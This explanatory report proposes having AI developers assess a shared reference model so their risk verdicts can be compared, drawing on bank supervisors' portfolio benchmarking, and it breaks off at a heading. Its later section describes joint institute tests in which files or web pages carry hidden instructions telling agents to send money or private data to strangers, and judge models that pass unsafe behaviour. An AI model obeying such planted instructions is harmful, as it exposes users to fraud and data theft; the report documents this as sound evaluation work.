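# Shared reference models for comparing AI developers' risk assessments

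## Why developers' risk verdicts cannot be compared directly

A shared reference model is an AI model that several developers each assess for risk using their own methods, so that differences between their conclusions reflect the methods and not the model. Bank supervisors run a similar exercise when they have every bank measure the risk of the same hypothetical portfolio. Before releasing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test them for abilities that could contribute to severe harm, for example helping to make a biological weapon or attack computer networks. Many also publish a policy on what they will do if a model has such abilities. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found that twelve companies had done so by December 2025 in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier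 AI Safety Policies* (2025).

Each company judges its own models by its own procedure. When one company rates its model low risk and another rates its own high risk, an outsider cannot tell whether the difference comes from the models or the procedures.

### How a developer reaches a verdict

A risk assessment procedure is the series of steps a developer follows to get from threat scenarios and tests to a conclusion about a model's risk. The steps are broadly the same everywhere. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows international standards and divides the process into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. Developers that sign the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary route to compliance with the EU's AI Act, commit to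 identifying the risks, analysing each one, deciding whether they are acceptable and, if they are not, adding safeguards and starting again.

A developer begins with a threat scenario, which describes who might cause harm and how the model might help. In one common scenario, a person with basic scientific training wants to make a known biological weapon. The developer then tests whether the model would make a difference. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes several ways to do this. A developer can compare the new model's scores with those of an earlier model that it judged safe enough to release. It can ask experts which obstacle stops most would-be attackers, such as a lack of laboratory skill, and check whether the model gets a novice past it. Or it can have novices carry out a harmless imitation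 of much of the attack, with and without the model, and measure how much more often they succeed with it. These methods differ in cost and strength of evidence, and developers choose among them based on their resources, the ability they expect the model to have and their release plans.

The result also depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out a model's full ability through better prompts, tools, further training or repeated attempts. Too little effort makes a model look weaker than it is.

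Next the developer compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which its policy calls for stronger safeguards. METR found such thresholds in nine of the twelve policies. The European Commission's Code requires signatories to make their risk tiers measurable and add a safety margin, partly because tests may have underestimated the model. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria and found that thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition. It scored only published documents, so a company's internal practice may be more exact.

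If the model reaches a threshold, the developer applies safeguards: input and output filters, training to refuse certain requests, access limits, and better protection against theft of the model. The developer then judges the remaining risk. Policies differ at this step. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some list the safeguards a given ability requires, while others call for a second assessment of the overall risk with the safeguards in place. Finally, the developer decides whether to release the model, restrict it or hold it back.

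A risk assessment ends with a determination of which thresholds the model crosses, which safeguards it needs and what risk remains. Two developers may both announce "low risk", one because its model lacks a dangerous ability and the other because its model has the ability but safeguards contain it.

### Two models and two procedures at once

Suppose developers A and B each assess the risk that their newest model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and A reports a low risk while B reports a high one. Perhaps both developers measured well and B's model is more dangerous. Perhaps the models are equally capable, but B's staff tried harder to elicit the capability or set a lower threshold for high risk. A's model could even be more dangerous, if A's tests missed what it can do. The reports are consistent with all of these explanations because both the model and the assessment procedure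 differ, a problem statisticians call confounding.

In a hypothetical example, developers A and B both score models from 0 to 100 and treat 50 or more as high risk. A gives its own model 35, and B gives its own model 60. The 25-point gap is the sum of the difference between the models and the difference between the developers' procedures, but the two scores alone don't show how much each contributes. To help separate them, each developer also assesses an identical copy of a third model.

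| | A's model | B's model | Shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A's procedure** | 35 | not run | 25 |
| **B's procedure** | not run | 60 | 45 |

The last column shows the same model under both procedures, so the 20-point difference between 25 and 45 comes from the procedures, apart from chance variation between test runs. If B's procedure also scores the other models about 20 points higher than A's does, the empty cells would be 55 for A's model under B's procedure and 40 for B's model under A's. Both models would then count as low risk under A's procedure and high risk under B's, and their scores would differ by only 5 points under either procedure.

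This calculation assumes that the gap between the procedures is the same for every model, but it may vary. B's testers might be unusually good at equipping a model with software tools, which would raise the score of a model that uses tools well but barely change the score of one that does not. The developers could not detect this by testing a single shared model, but they might by testing several different ones. In this example, both developers would have called the shared model low risk, because 25 and 45 are both below 50. If they had exchanged only their verdicts, they would have seemed to agree. To compare their procedures, they also need to exchange results from the intermediate steps, or use a shared model that scores close to the thresholds.

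Developers' own reports seldom contain enough detail for readers to compare their risk verdicts. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) says that the safety conclusions in model cards, which developers publish alongside their models, come with no traceable method and that their reproducibility is "near zero". That rating is the paper's own, and the paper argues for stricter publication rules, so it deserves some caution. Still, the paper's main observation is plausible: a claim about a model's test score is easier to check than a claim that the model is safe enough, but the safety claim matters more.

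### What a reference system is

Developers would share a reference system, which is an AI model with stated tools, safeguards and setting of use that every participant receives in identical form. The model's name alone would not fix what the participants test, because a model that can search the web and run code can pose different risks from the same model in a plain chat window. Safeguards matter as much. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) criticizes companies and outside evaluators for often testing a model either before or after its safeguards are in place, and rarely both. If A tested a shared model with its filters off and B tested it with them on, they would be assessing two systems again. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, is a natural candidate, since each developer can run the same model on its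 own machines.

Public benchmarks apply the same tasks and scoring to different models, whereas a reference system has different developers assess the same model using their own tests, thresholds and judgement. A benchmark score is also only a small step towards a risk determination, and even these scores are less uniform than they look. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) compiles 5,079 reported results for 401 models on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. About 98% of the results lack at least one detail needed to reproduce them. In 11 cases, the same model's scores from different set-ups were too far apart to count as comparable. Eleven is a small number, but MMLU-Pro is simple to run, and testers have far more choices to make in a simulated attack with human volunteers.

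Developers also estimate how much risk a model adds relative to a baseline, which is the world without the model. In the policies that METR quotes, OpenAI measures help with biological and chemical weapons against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measures against a world without generative AI. These two baselines are fairly close, since chatbots reached the general public only in late 2022. A developer whose baseline included today's open-weight models would find much less added risk in the same model. The baseline is therefore part of a developer's procedure, and a reference system is one way to find out how much the choice of baseline matters. Stelling and colleagues report that several developers measure risk relative to competitors, so their baseline moves, and the verdict on an unchanged model could fall simply because a rival released a stronger one.

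A third party that tests a developer's model applies its own methods, and the result is evidence about the model. It may also show that the developer overlooked something. If one third party tested every developer's model in the same way, the models could be compared, and *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* recommends moving measurement to third parties largely because the companies' own numbers are rarely comparable. But developers would still make release decisions by their own procedures, and the tests would not show how those procedures differ.

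The closest match in name is the "safe reference model" of the European Commission's Code. It serves as a yardstick by which a developer can show that another model needs less scrutiny. A model can be a safe reference model for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the publication of the safety and security chapter, or it has gone through the full assessment, the developer has found its risks acceptable, and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
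2. The developer has "sufficient visibility" into its design, abilities and safeguards. The Code presumes this for the developer's own models, and for any other model if the developer has all the information that a full assessment would need, including the parameters.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

A second model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm, if it scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks (within a negligible margin of error), and if no known difference between the two models could be expected to raise the risk materially. The developer is then exempt from some of the Code's requirements, such as giving independent evaluators access after release. This compliance rule uses the same reasoning as the score comparison with an earlier model.

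Each developer picks its own safe reference model and must regard that model's risk as acceptable before the comparison starts. In a shared exercise, every developer assesses the same system, and the aim is to collect their verdicts on it. The system need not be safe. One that only some developers judged dangerous would probably be more informative than one they all judged safe.

### Comparison is not calibration

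Calibrating an instrument means checking it against a standard of known value, as a shopkeeper does by putting a one-kilogram weight on a scale. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) adds the idea of traceability, an unbroken chain of calibrations that leads back to a recognised standard, with the uncertainty stated at each link. If two shopkeepers weigh the same sack of flour and one scale reads 9 kilograms and the other 11, they know that at least one scale is wrong, but not which one, or whether both are.

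Like the sack of flour, a shared AI model has a true value that nobody knows. Its risk can't be measured directly, because the harms that worry developers most are rare or have never happened, and nobody can stage them. There is also no recognised standard against which to check a measurement. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes current measurement in AI risk assessment as generally short on standardisation, repeatability and precision. Calibration is possible where somebody has settled the right answers in advance. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) sets out such a protocol for AI systems that judge scientific claims. Some cases are sound and others contain one documented inconsistency, and a good judge accepts the sound ones and catches the inconsistencies. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) uses calibration in a statistical sense, in which an assessor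 who claims 90% confidence should be right about 90% of the time. Testing this requires a record of outcomes, and no such record exists for catastrophic misuse of AI.

Comparison among peers does put a floor under the error. Suppose two developers estimate what share of novices would complete a simulated laboratory task with the shared model's help, and one arrives at 10% and the other at 50%. Whatever the true share is, at least one of them is wrong by 20 percentage points or more. For any two estimates *x* and *y* of an unknown value *t*,

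|*x* − *t*| + |*y* − *t*| ≥ |*x* − *y*|,

so the larger of the two errors is at least half the gap. Agreement offers no matching guarantee. If both developers spend too little effort on elicitation, they may both arrive at 10% when the truth is 50%. Repeating the measurement does not help with this, since repetition reduces random error and leaves a systematic bias where it was. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends independent measurement with different instruments or physical principles. For AI developers, the nearest equivalent would be participants whose test methods have little in common.

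Two developers' risk verdicts can be compared directly only if both developers are estimating the same thing. If developer A's threshold is about how much a model helps novices and developer B's is about how much it helps experts, they can reach opposite verdicts on the same model without either making a mistake. Better measurement will not resolve that disagreement, because it is about policy.

### Where the idea comes from

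A short search found no published proposal for AI developers to apply their own procedures to common models. One may still exist, particularly since laboratories may test each other's models under other names. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly recommends that laboratories share their tests so that others can run them and compare scores. This would not reveal each developer's thresholds or final judgement. Government institutes have gone further in one respect, by testing models jointly. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) lists three joint testing exercises that the international network of AI safety institutes published between November 2024 and July 2025, and its search found no later one. The participants were public bodies, which do not decide whether to release a model.

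*What we can learn from stress testing for AI regulation* draws lessons from the stress tests that central banks use to check whether banks could survive an economic shock. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) borrows from the Basel rules on bank capital and recommends standardised tables, disclosure and audit rights to stop AI developers from gaming their risk figures. Neither paper includes an exercise in which all developers assess the same model. The idea for such an exercise comes from bank supervisors, who give every bank the same portfolio to assess.

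## How bank supervisors test risk models on identical portfolios

A bank must fund part of its loans and investments with its owners' money, called capital, so that the owners take the first losses. Riskier assets require more capital. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors that sets international capital standards, at first fixed a risk weight for each broad class of asset, which is the percentage of the asset's value that counts towards the capital requirement. At the minimum ratio of 8%, a €100 loan with a risk weight of 50% requires €4 of capital. Later standards let a bank measure risk with its own models once its supervisor has approved them. In the Basel II text of 2004, the committee wanted to give banks an incentive to adopt these more risk-sensitive methods.

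The standards deliberately leave banks some freedom in how they model risk. In the second trading-book report of the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013), supervisors argue that banks have different investment strategies and local practices, and that the financial system could become less stable if every bank modelled risk the same way. But a bank needs less capital if its model estimates less risk, so a low estimate may reflect a lenient model instead of safe assets.

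The Basel Committee's banking-book report, *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (July 2013), compared the average risk weights of 67 banks, which ranged from 11% to 62%. To measure how much of this spread came from the banks' assets, analysts kept each bank's asset mix but replaced its own risk weights with the industry average for each asset class. The resulting figures had a correlation of more than 60% with the real ones, so a large part of the spread came from differences in asset mix. After also allowing for differences within each class, the Committee estimated that real differences in risk explained up to three quarters of the variation. The rest came from the practices of banks and their supervisors. To study those practices directly, supervisors run hypothetical portfolio exercises.

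### One exercise, step by step

The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that works with national bank supervisors on common rules, runs an exercise of this kind every year. The EBA's *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) covers 43 banks from 13 countries. These are all the EU banking groups with an approved internal model for market risk, the risk of losing money when prices move. EU law requires them to take part.

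To create the test, the EBA defined 105 financial instruments, most of them simple, across shares, interest rates, currencies, commodities and credit spreads (the extra interest that a riskier borrower pays). It used them to build 168 portfolios, most of which contained a single instrument, while the broadest spanned all five asset classes. The EBA gave every bank the same written specification, which set the currency for each answer and excluded the cost of funding the positions.

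On 30 January 2025 the banks entered all the positions in their own systems. They then let the instruments age without trading or hedging them. At 5.30 p.m. on 6 February each bank recorded the value of every instrument.

The EBA compared those valuations before the banks calculated any risk, because a bank that has misread a contract's terms will report a different risk figure for a reason unrelated to its risk model. When a price fell outside the middle half of the answers, the bank's national supervisor had to look into it and could ask the bank to price the instrument again. By construction, this rule flags half of all prices. It still catches old mistakes, such as some banks' practice of reporting bond prices without the interest that has built up since the last payment, which the EBA has repeatedly asked them to include.

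The banks calculated their risk measures between 2 and 13 June. Value at risk (VaR) is the ten-day loss that a portfolio should exceed only 1% of the time. Stressed VaR is the same measure calculated with data from a year of severe market stress. The incremental risk charge is the one-year loss from defaults and credit rating changes that a portfolio should exceed only 0.1% of the time. Banks reported VaR daily and could report the other two measures weekly. The EBA then averaged the results for each portfolio over the two weeks.

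The EBA then looked for outliers, which it defined as answers more than two standard deviations from the median. It calculated the standard deviation without the top and bottom 5% of answers, so that extreme answers would not inflate it. It also excluded outliers from the benchmark, so the published spread covers only the remaining banks. The EBA sent the list of outliers to the national supervisors, who raised them with their banks. It asked the supervisors to judge each bank's results, explain any deviation and state what they planned to do about it.

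### What the trading-book exercises found

The Basel Committee published its first exercise of this type in January 2013, as part of its *Regulatory consistency assessment programme (RCAP)*. Fifteen international banks ran their models on 26 portfolios, most of them simple, over 20 trading days. The Committee later corrected its published results for one portfolio.

To turn model results into capital, supervisors multiply a bank's VaR and stressed VaR by at least three:

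capital = *m*₁ × VaR + *m*₂ × stressed VaR, with *m*₁ and *m*₂ ≥ 3.

Supervisors raise the multipliers used to convert value at risk (VaR) into capital when they find weaknesses in a bank's model or when actual losses exceed VaR too often. In the first exercise, the standard deviation of implied capital was 31% of the mean. It was 23% with every multiplier set to three, so part of the variation came from the supervisors' multipliers.

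The second exercise, published by the Basel Committee in December 2013, covered 17 banks from nine jurisdictions and 42 portfolios. The banks also filled in questionnaires about their methods. In September 2013, teams of typically five to eight supervisors visited six of the banks to ask about their models and clear up doubtful data. On the two most diversified portfolios, the standard deviation of implied capital was between 24% and 30% of the mean. On the broader of the two, one bank's models implied €6.3 million of capital and another's €19.7 million. This time, applying the same multiplier to every bank did not reduce the spread, and the Committee attributed the vast majority of it to banks' modelling choices.

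Banks' risk estimates differed much more for some individual positions than for the diversified portfolios. The differences shrank as the Committee added positions, because a bank's unusual modelling of one product mattered less in a larger mix. Similar overall figures can therefore hide sharp disagreement about the parts. The same may well be true of AI developers' overall risk verdicts, which is one reason to collect answers for each threat scenario separately.

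Seven of the portfolios contained correlation products, complex positions whose value depends on how likely many borrowers are to default together. Only ten banks took part in this half of the exercise, and their specialised models for these products varied more than their VaR models. The floor that supervisors place under the modelled charge varied more than any other measure. Every bank calculated it with the same formula but used its own estimates of how likely borrowers were to default and how much would be lost if they did. The Committee concluded that floors may fail to reduce variation if they rest on modelled inputs. A common capability threshold for AI models would have the same weakness if each developer supplied its own test scores.

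The Basel Committee also investigated why the banks' VaR figures differed. Many banks calculate VaR by applying past market movements to today's portfolio, which gives a list of daily profits and losses, and then taking a loss near the bad end of the list. Each bank chooses how many years of data to use, how to estimate a percentile from a limited number of days, and whether to calculate ten-day losses directly or multiply a one-day loss by the square root of ten (about 3.2). The Committee collected enough data to recalculate every bank's VaR with the same three choices, which reduced the variation by about a third. The remaining two thirds arose because banks calculated different profits and losses for the same portfolio on the same past days.

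After the first exercise, the Committee suspected that the incremental risk charge varied so much between banks because it covers rarer losses than VaR, with a probability of 0.1% instead of 1%. It tested this in the second exercise by having banks recalculate the charge for their largest diversified portfolio at the 1% level, and the variation hardly changed. The banks' assumptions about how often borrowers default, and how often they default together, mattered more.

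Supervisors have also used hypothetical portfolios to try out rules before adopting them. The Basel Committee's *Analysis of the trading book hypothetical portfolio exercise* (2014) reports a test in which banks applied draft capital rules to such portfolios. Only a small proportion of the banks calculated two of the new charges correctly, and the Committee promised clearer definitions. Differences between banks' results in such a test are evidence of unclear rules more than of problems at the banks.

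The EBA has the longest run of comparable results. It measures dispersion as the gap between the 75th and 25th percentile answers divided by the sum of the two. The table gives the average across portfolios for each exercise since 2020.

| Exercise | VaR | Stressed VaR | Incremental risk charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 18% | 29% | 49% |
| 2021 | 27% | 31% | 43% |
| 2022 | 21% | 28% | 45% |
| 2023 | 16% | 21% | 42% |
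| 2024 | 14% | 21% | 44% |
| 2025 | 14% | 27% | 43% |

At a dispersion of 14%, a bank at the 75th percentile reports about a third more risk than a bank at the 25th. At 43%, it reports two and a half times as much. Banks' VaR figures have converged, while the dispersion of their incremental risk charges has barely changed since 2021. The EBA attributed the 2021 jump in VaR dispersion to market volatility during the Covid pandemic, which raised all the risk figures and widened the differences between them, rather than to worse models. A change in dispersion from one year to the next can thus reflect the conditions of the test.

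The clearest improvement in 2025 came from better instructions. In the previous exercise, the banks' valuations of currency instruments had a dispersion of 19%. The EBA clarified how to enter currency forwards, which are contracts to exchange currencies at a set rate on a later date, and dispersion fell to 3%. The dispersion of the banks' VaR figures for currencies did not fall. It was 9% in 2024 and 11% in 2025, which is consistent with the EBA's remark that this kind of booking error does not affect the risk measures. Participants must agree on what they are testing before their risk models can be compared, but the models can still produce different results afterwards.

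Some of the remaining dispersion comes from choices that the rules permit. For stressed VaR, each bank picks the year that was worst for its own real portfolio, and most choose a period that includes either 2008–2009 or 2011. Among the 22 banks that used 2008–2009, dispersion for equities was 18%, against 32% for the full sample. For currencies it was 11% against 26%. For credit spreads the difference was smaller, at 29% against 36%. AI developers make a comparable choice when they pick the baseline for measuring added risk.

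Banks' VaR estimates vary even among banks that use the same named method. About two thirds of the banks calculate VaR by historical simulation, which replays past market movements. When the EBA looked at these banks alone, dispersion fell from 18% to 15% for equities but rose slightly for currencies and commodities. These banks still weight their data differently, and some measure price changes in absolute terms while others use relative terms. Two AI developers that both report an "uplift study" could differ just as much in how they run it.

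National supervisors returned assessments of 39 banks. They found that 25 were in line with the benchmark and 14 overestimated or underestimated their capital needs. They considered 12 of these deviations justified, which left one unexplained underestimate and one unexplained overestimate. Supervisors gave 36 reasons for deviations, and the most common was a difference in method, with ten mentions. Three others had six mentions each: the test portfolios did not resemble the bank's actual business, the bank used proxies (substitute data for a risk it could not model directly), and the bank had calibrated its model differently or with different data. Supervisors planned or reported action on three banks.

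The small number of unexplained cases is only partly reassuring. The supervisors who explained the deviations work for the same authorities that approve the models, and attributing a deviation to "a difference in method" does not show that the method is sound.

### Loans that almost never default

Trading models have plenty of data because prices move every day, but large companies, major banks and governments rarely default, so lenders have almost no losses from which to estimate the risk. Supervisors call such loans low-default portfolios. They are the closest banking equivalent of the catastrophes that AI developers try to assess, and the Basel Committee studied them in its July 2013 exercise.

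The Committee sent 32 large banks from 13 jurisdictions a list of borrowers made up of 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 companies. Banks reported each borrower's probability of default, meaning the chance that the borrower fails to pay within a year. Banks using the more advanced approach also reported the loss given default, the share of the loan they expected to lose if that happened. Banks reported only on borrowers to which they had exposure, because the Committee wanted the estimates that banks use in practice. Most governments and banks on the list received estimates from more than half of the participants, and more than a third of the companies received at least ten.

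The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier than others, but disagreed about how risky each one was. For many government borrowers, the middle half of the estimates of loss given default spanned 25 to 35 percentage points. Many banks had assigned one fixed loss figure to most of their low-default loans, and that figure differed from bank to bank. Some banks also gave lower probabilities of default to borrowers from their own region.

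If AI developers behave like the banks, they may agree that one model is more dangerous than another and still disagree about whether either crosses a threshold. Agreement on rankings would help in choosing which models to examine first, but it would not settle release decisions, which depend on the level of risk.

The Committee then worked out which estimate caused more of the disagreement. It measured how far the risk weights implied by each bank's answers were from the median. For governments, the standard deviation of these differences was 110%. It fell to 57% when the Committee gave every bank the same probability of default for each borrower, and to 31% when it instead gave every bank the same loss given default. Loss given default also mattered more for loans to banks and companies, although the gap was smaller. It is hard to estimate for such borrowers because there are few records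 of what lenders recovered after a default.

The effect on capital was considerable. The Committee assumed that each bank started with a capital ratio of 10% and calculated what the ratio would be if the bank used the median risk weights for governments, banks and companies. Twenty-two of the 32 banks stayed within one percentage point of 10%. The largest fall was 2.2 points and the largest rise was 1.8. The calculation assumes that the borrowers on the list represent each bank's wider lending to these groups, but the list covered on average less than 10% of the participants' lending to companies.

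Visits to 12 of the banks showed how they coped with the lack of data. Some had estimated the risk of large companies from the defaults of small and medium-sized ones. Two had submitted estimates from data that did not include the 2008 financial crisis, and their supervisors had already told them to rebuild the models. Where data ran out, the banks relied on expert judgement. The Committee found that this judgement pushed estimates both up and down, with no pattern of erring on the side of caution. This is probably the most relevant finding for AI risk assessment, which depends on judgement far more than a bank's credit model does.

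The EBA (2026) reports that the variability of estimated default probabilities declined in several asset classes between 2015 and 2024, while the variability of estimated loss given default stayed broadly stable, declining slightly. Those figures cover banks' credit models in general, including loans with ample default data, so they do not show that estimates for low-default borrowers have converged.

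### The limits that supervisors state

The Basel Committee did not try to decide how much variation is acceptable in either of its larger 2013 exercises, and in the trading-book exercise it explicitly declined to judge whether a bank's modelling choices were correct. For credit risk, it explains that the "true" level of risk is unknown. Two banks may report the same figure based on faulty estimates, and a bank far from the median is not necessarily wrong. The Committee also warned against letting benchmarks look like "safe harbour" values, which banks could adopt without further thought, or letting them lower the overall level of capital.

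Supervisors also distinguish test results from results for banks' real portfolios. The EBA describes its results as "potential rather than actual variations". In the Basel Committee's work on correlation products, the floor under the modelled charge was binding in only four of 68 test results, yet four of the ten banks reported that it was binding for their real portfolios. Test portfolios contain far fewer positions than real ones, and supervisors cannot use them to test extra capital charges that they calculate on a bank's whole business.

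Identical portfolios suit specialised banks least. The EBA finds its portfolios generally relevant to large banks with significant trading, but less relevant to smaller ones, for which it has included simpler instruments since 2019. It still finds it hard to design an exercise that suits a specialised bank. Such a bank can produce an odd result because it has little reason to model the test positions well. For the same reason, an AI developer whose procedure concentrates on cyberattacks could look careless in an exercise about biological weapons.

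The EBA credits some of the improvement in the banks' data to clearer instructions and the banks' growing practice with the exercise. When banks see similar portfolios every year, part of the convergence in their results may come from familiarity with the test.

For 2026, the EBA has stopped collecting internal-model data for market risk. Under upcoming trading-book rules, it expects most banks that now use internal models to switch to a standardised approach, in which the regulator sets the method. Collecting the data would therefore burden banks and supervisors for little benefit. The EBA is concentrating on the standardised approach and preparing templates for the new type of internal model for 2027. The main part of the standardised approach had a dispersion of 8% in 2025, lower than any of the internal-model measures. Common methods make results easier to compare, but they lose some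 of the sensitivity to each bank's own risks that led supervisors to allow internal models.

### Where the analogy with AI models holds and fails

The largest difference between the bank exercises and a shared reference system is what participants receive. The specification of a hypothetical portfolio lists every instrument, its size and its terms, so a bank that reads it correctly knows exactly what it holds, and the uncertainty is about what markets and borrowers will do. A developer that receives a reference system has to test it to find out what it can do, and two developers with identical copies may discover different abilities. The banks' price check has no full equivalent for AI systems. An organiser could confirm that every participant is running the same system, for example by comparing its answers to a fixed set of questions, but this would show only that the copies match. No bank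 exercise offers a precedent for discovering a system's abilities, which may be the largest source of disagreement between developers.

| Feature | Bank exercise | Shared AI model | Does the analogy hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item under test | Fully specified on paper | Abilities emerge only through testing | No |
| Method | Each bank's own approved model | Each developer's own procedure | Yes, but AI procedures do not need a supervisor's approval in the same way |
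| Incentive | A lower estimate saves capital | A lower estimate can mean fewer safeguards or an earlier release | Yes |
| First check | Banks price the same instruments before measuring risk | Participants can confirm that they run the same system, but not what it can do | Partly |
| Answer | An amount of money or a percentage | Test results, threshold decisions and a verdict that is often in words | Partly |
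| Loss data | Daily for trading, scarce for low-default loans | None for catastrophic misuse | Only roughly, for low-default loans |
| Check against events | Supervisors count the days on which losses exceeded VaR | No record of catastrophes to count | No |
| Participants | 15 to 43 banks | Twelve developers with published policies in late 2025 | Partly, with less room for statistics |
| Resemblance to real business | Weak for specialised banks | Weak if the shared model differs greatly from a developer's own | Yes, including the weakness |

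## What happened when several testers examined the same AI model

The closest AI counterparts to the bank exercises are a few joint tests in which several organisations examined the same models. Government institutes ran three in 2024 and 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. The participants mostly wanted to learn how to test, so they published scores and lessons about method more often than conclusions about risk.

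### Three institutes and one open-weight model

In October and November 2024, the AI safety institutes of the US, the UK and Singapore ran the same benchmarks on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), to which all three belonged, published the results of this trial run for joint testing. The model is long out of date, but the scores differed for reasons that are not specific to it.

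The institutes chose three public benchmarks. GSM8K consists of school-level maths word problems. SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that can't be answered from the text, so a model that invents an answer loses marks. The third, MMMLU, covers fourteen languages, but only the US institute ran it. The network acknowledged that current models probably scored too close to the top of GSM8K and SQuAD 2.0 for either benchmark to distinguish between them. It used both anyway because it wanted to learn how joint testing works.

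| Institute | GSM8K, share of correct answers | SQuAD 2.0, F1 score | Prompt for SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2% (at first 89.9%) | 77.5% | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 73.3% ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4% ± 0.5 | 82.7% ± 0.3 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

GSM8K should have been the easiest test to agree on, because every problem has one right answer. All three institutes showed the model eight solved problems and had it reason step by step, and the US and Singapore used the same eight. Their results still differed by more than 5 percentage points. The teams then exchanged code and logs, read the model's answers together and found two causes. One was output parsing, the step in which a program picks the final answer out of the model's text. If the program picks out the wrong text,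 it marks a correct answer as wrong. The other was the limit on tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A model that reaches the limit while still reasoning never gives its answer.

After the teams fixed this, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%. The share of problems marked wrong fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so about six in ten of the model's apparent mistakes had come from the test set-up. The UK and US institutes' scores still differed slightly, and their reported ranges do not overlap, perhaps because the UK used different worked examples.

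On SQuAD 2.0 the institutes wrote different prompts on purpose, to see how much it mattered. The F1 score combines precision (how much of what the model answers is right) and recall (how much of the right answer it gives):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The US institute spent extra time refining its instructions, and its score was 9.4 points higher than the UK institute's. The difference did not come from a mistake by any of the testers. The network responded by reporting a range of scores across prompting strategies, and noted that the right amount of prompt engineering depends on the purpose of the test.

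In a shared exercise among developers, the organiser should find parsing errors and have them fixed, because they do not reflect how a developer judges risk. The organiser should leave differences in prompting effort in place, because that effort is part of each developer's procedure and evening it out would remove some of what the exercise is supposed to measure. The two kinds of difference look the same in the scores, and the institutes could tell them apart only because they had shared their logs.

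The network also listed differences that can arise before testing starts, including the exact version of the model, the hosting service and quantisation (storing the parameters at lower precision to save memory). Two testers reporting results for "Llama 3.1 405B" may therefore have run slightly different systems.

### Judging answers that have no single correct form

The network's second exercise, in February 2025, involved a harder kind of scoring. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes tested the safeguards of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. Singapore ran the tests in every language. Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin Chinese and Japanese tests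 with the same settings but a slightly different inference environment (the hardware and software that run the model).

Because one institute did nearly all the testing, the exercise offers little evidence of how much whole testing procedures differ, but it offers more about human judgement. Each institute had people read the answers in its languages and decide whether they were acceptable. Some annotators changed their minds when they returned to the same prompt, and the institutes added a "not applicable" category for cases that did not fit. Most languages had few reviewers and little cross-checking, so it is hard to tell how often two people would have disagreed on an answer.

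The third exercise moved from chat to agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task in several steps. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. The evidence is more than a year old, since the network had published its results by 17 July 2025 (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network*, 2025).

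Singapore led one half of the exercise, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as email and file access. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful. In others the request was innocent, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to send money or private data to a stranger. People and two other AI models, called judge models, then assessed whether the tested models had behaved safely.

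The two judge models disagreed with the human annotators on an average of about 23% and 28% of tasks, according to the UK AI Security Institute's summary, *International joint testing exercise*. The rates varied by language, from 15% to 36% for the first model and from 23% to 41% for the second. Some disagreements were about the task. When a user asked an agent to move money out of stolen accounts, the annotators recognised the request as malicious, but the judge models classed it as innocent. Other disagreements were about the agent's behaviour. When agents began a harmful task and then stopped to ask for clarification, the annotators failed them for starting, while some judge models passed them because they had not finished.

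The annotators also disagreed with each other about borderline cases, such as whether it is acceptable to send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Some forced every case into pass or fail, while others marked some cases "not applicable". Seah and colleagues recommend settling the criteria for ambiguous tasks before testing begins.

These were pass-or-fail judgements on single transcripts, with written criteria. A developer's risk verdict rests on many such judgements. Some errors may cancel out across a large set of transcripts, much as banks' differences shrank in diversified portfolios. But the judge models were more lenient than people in most languages, and adding transcripts would not remove that bias.

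Annotators in Canada found a further problem when they compared English with Farsi. On the tasks about sensitive information, one model's pass rate was 8 percentage points higher in Farsi. They suspected that the model was worse at following the malicious instructions in Farsi, since its tools failed more often, and they expected it to become less safe in Farsi as it became more capable. A model can therefore pass either by refusing malicious instructions or by failing to carry them out, so two assessors could accept the same pass rate and still draw different conclusions about the risk.

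### Changing the settings of a hacking test

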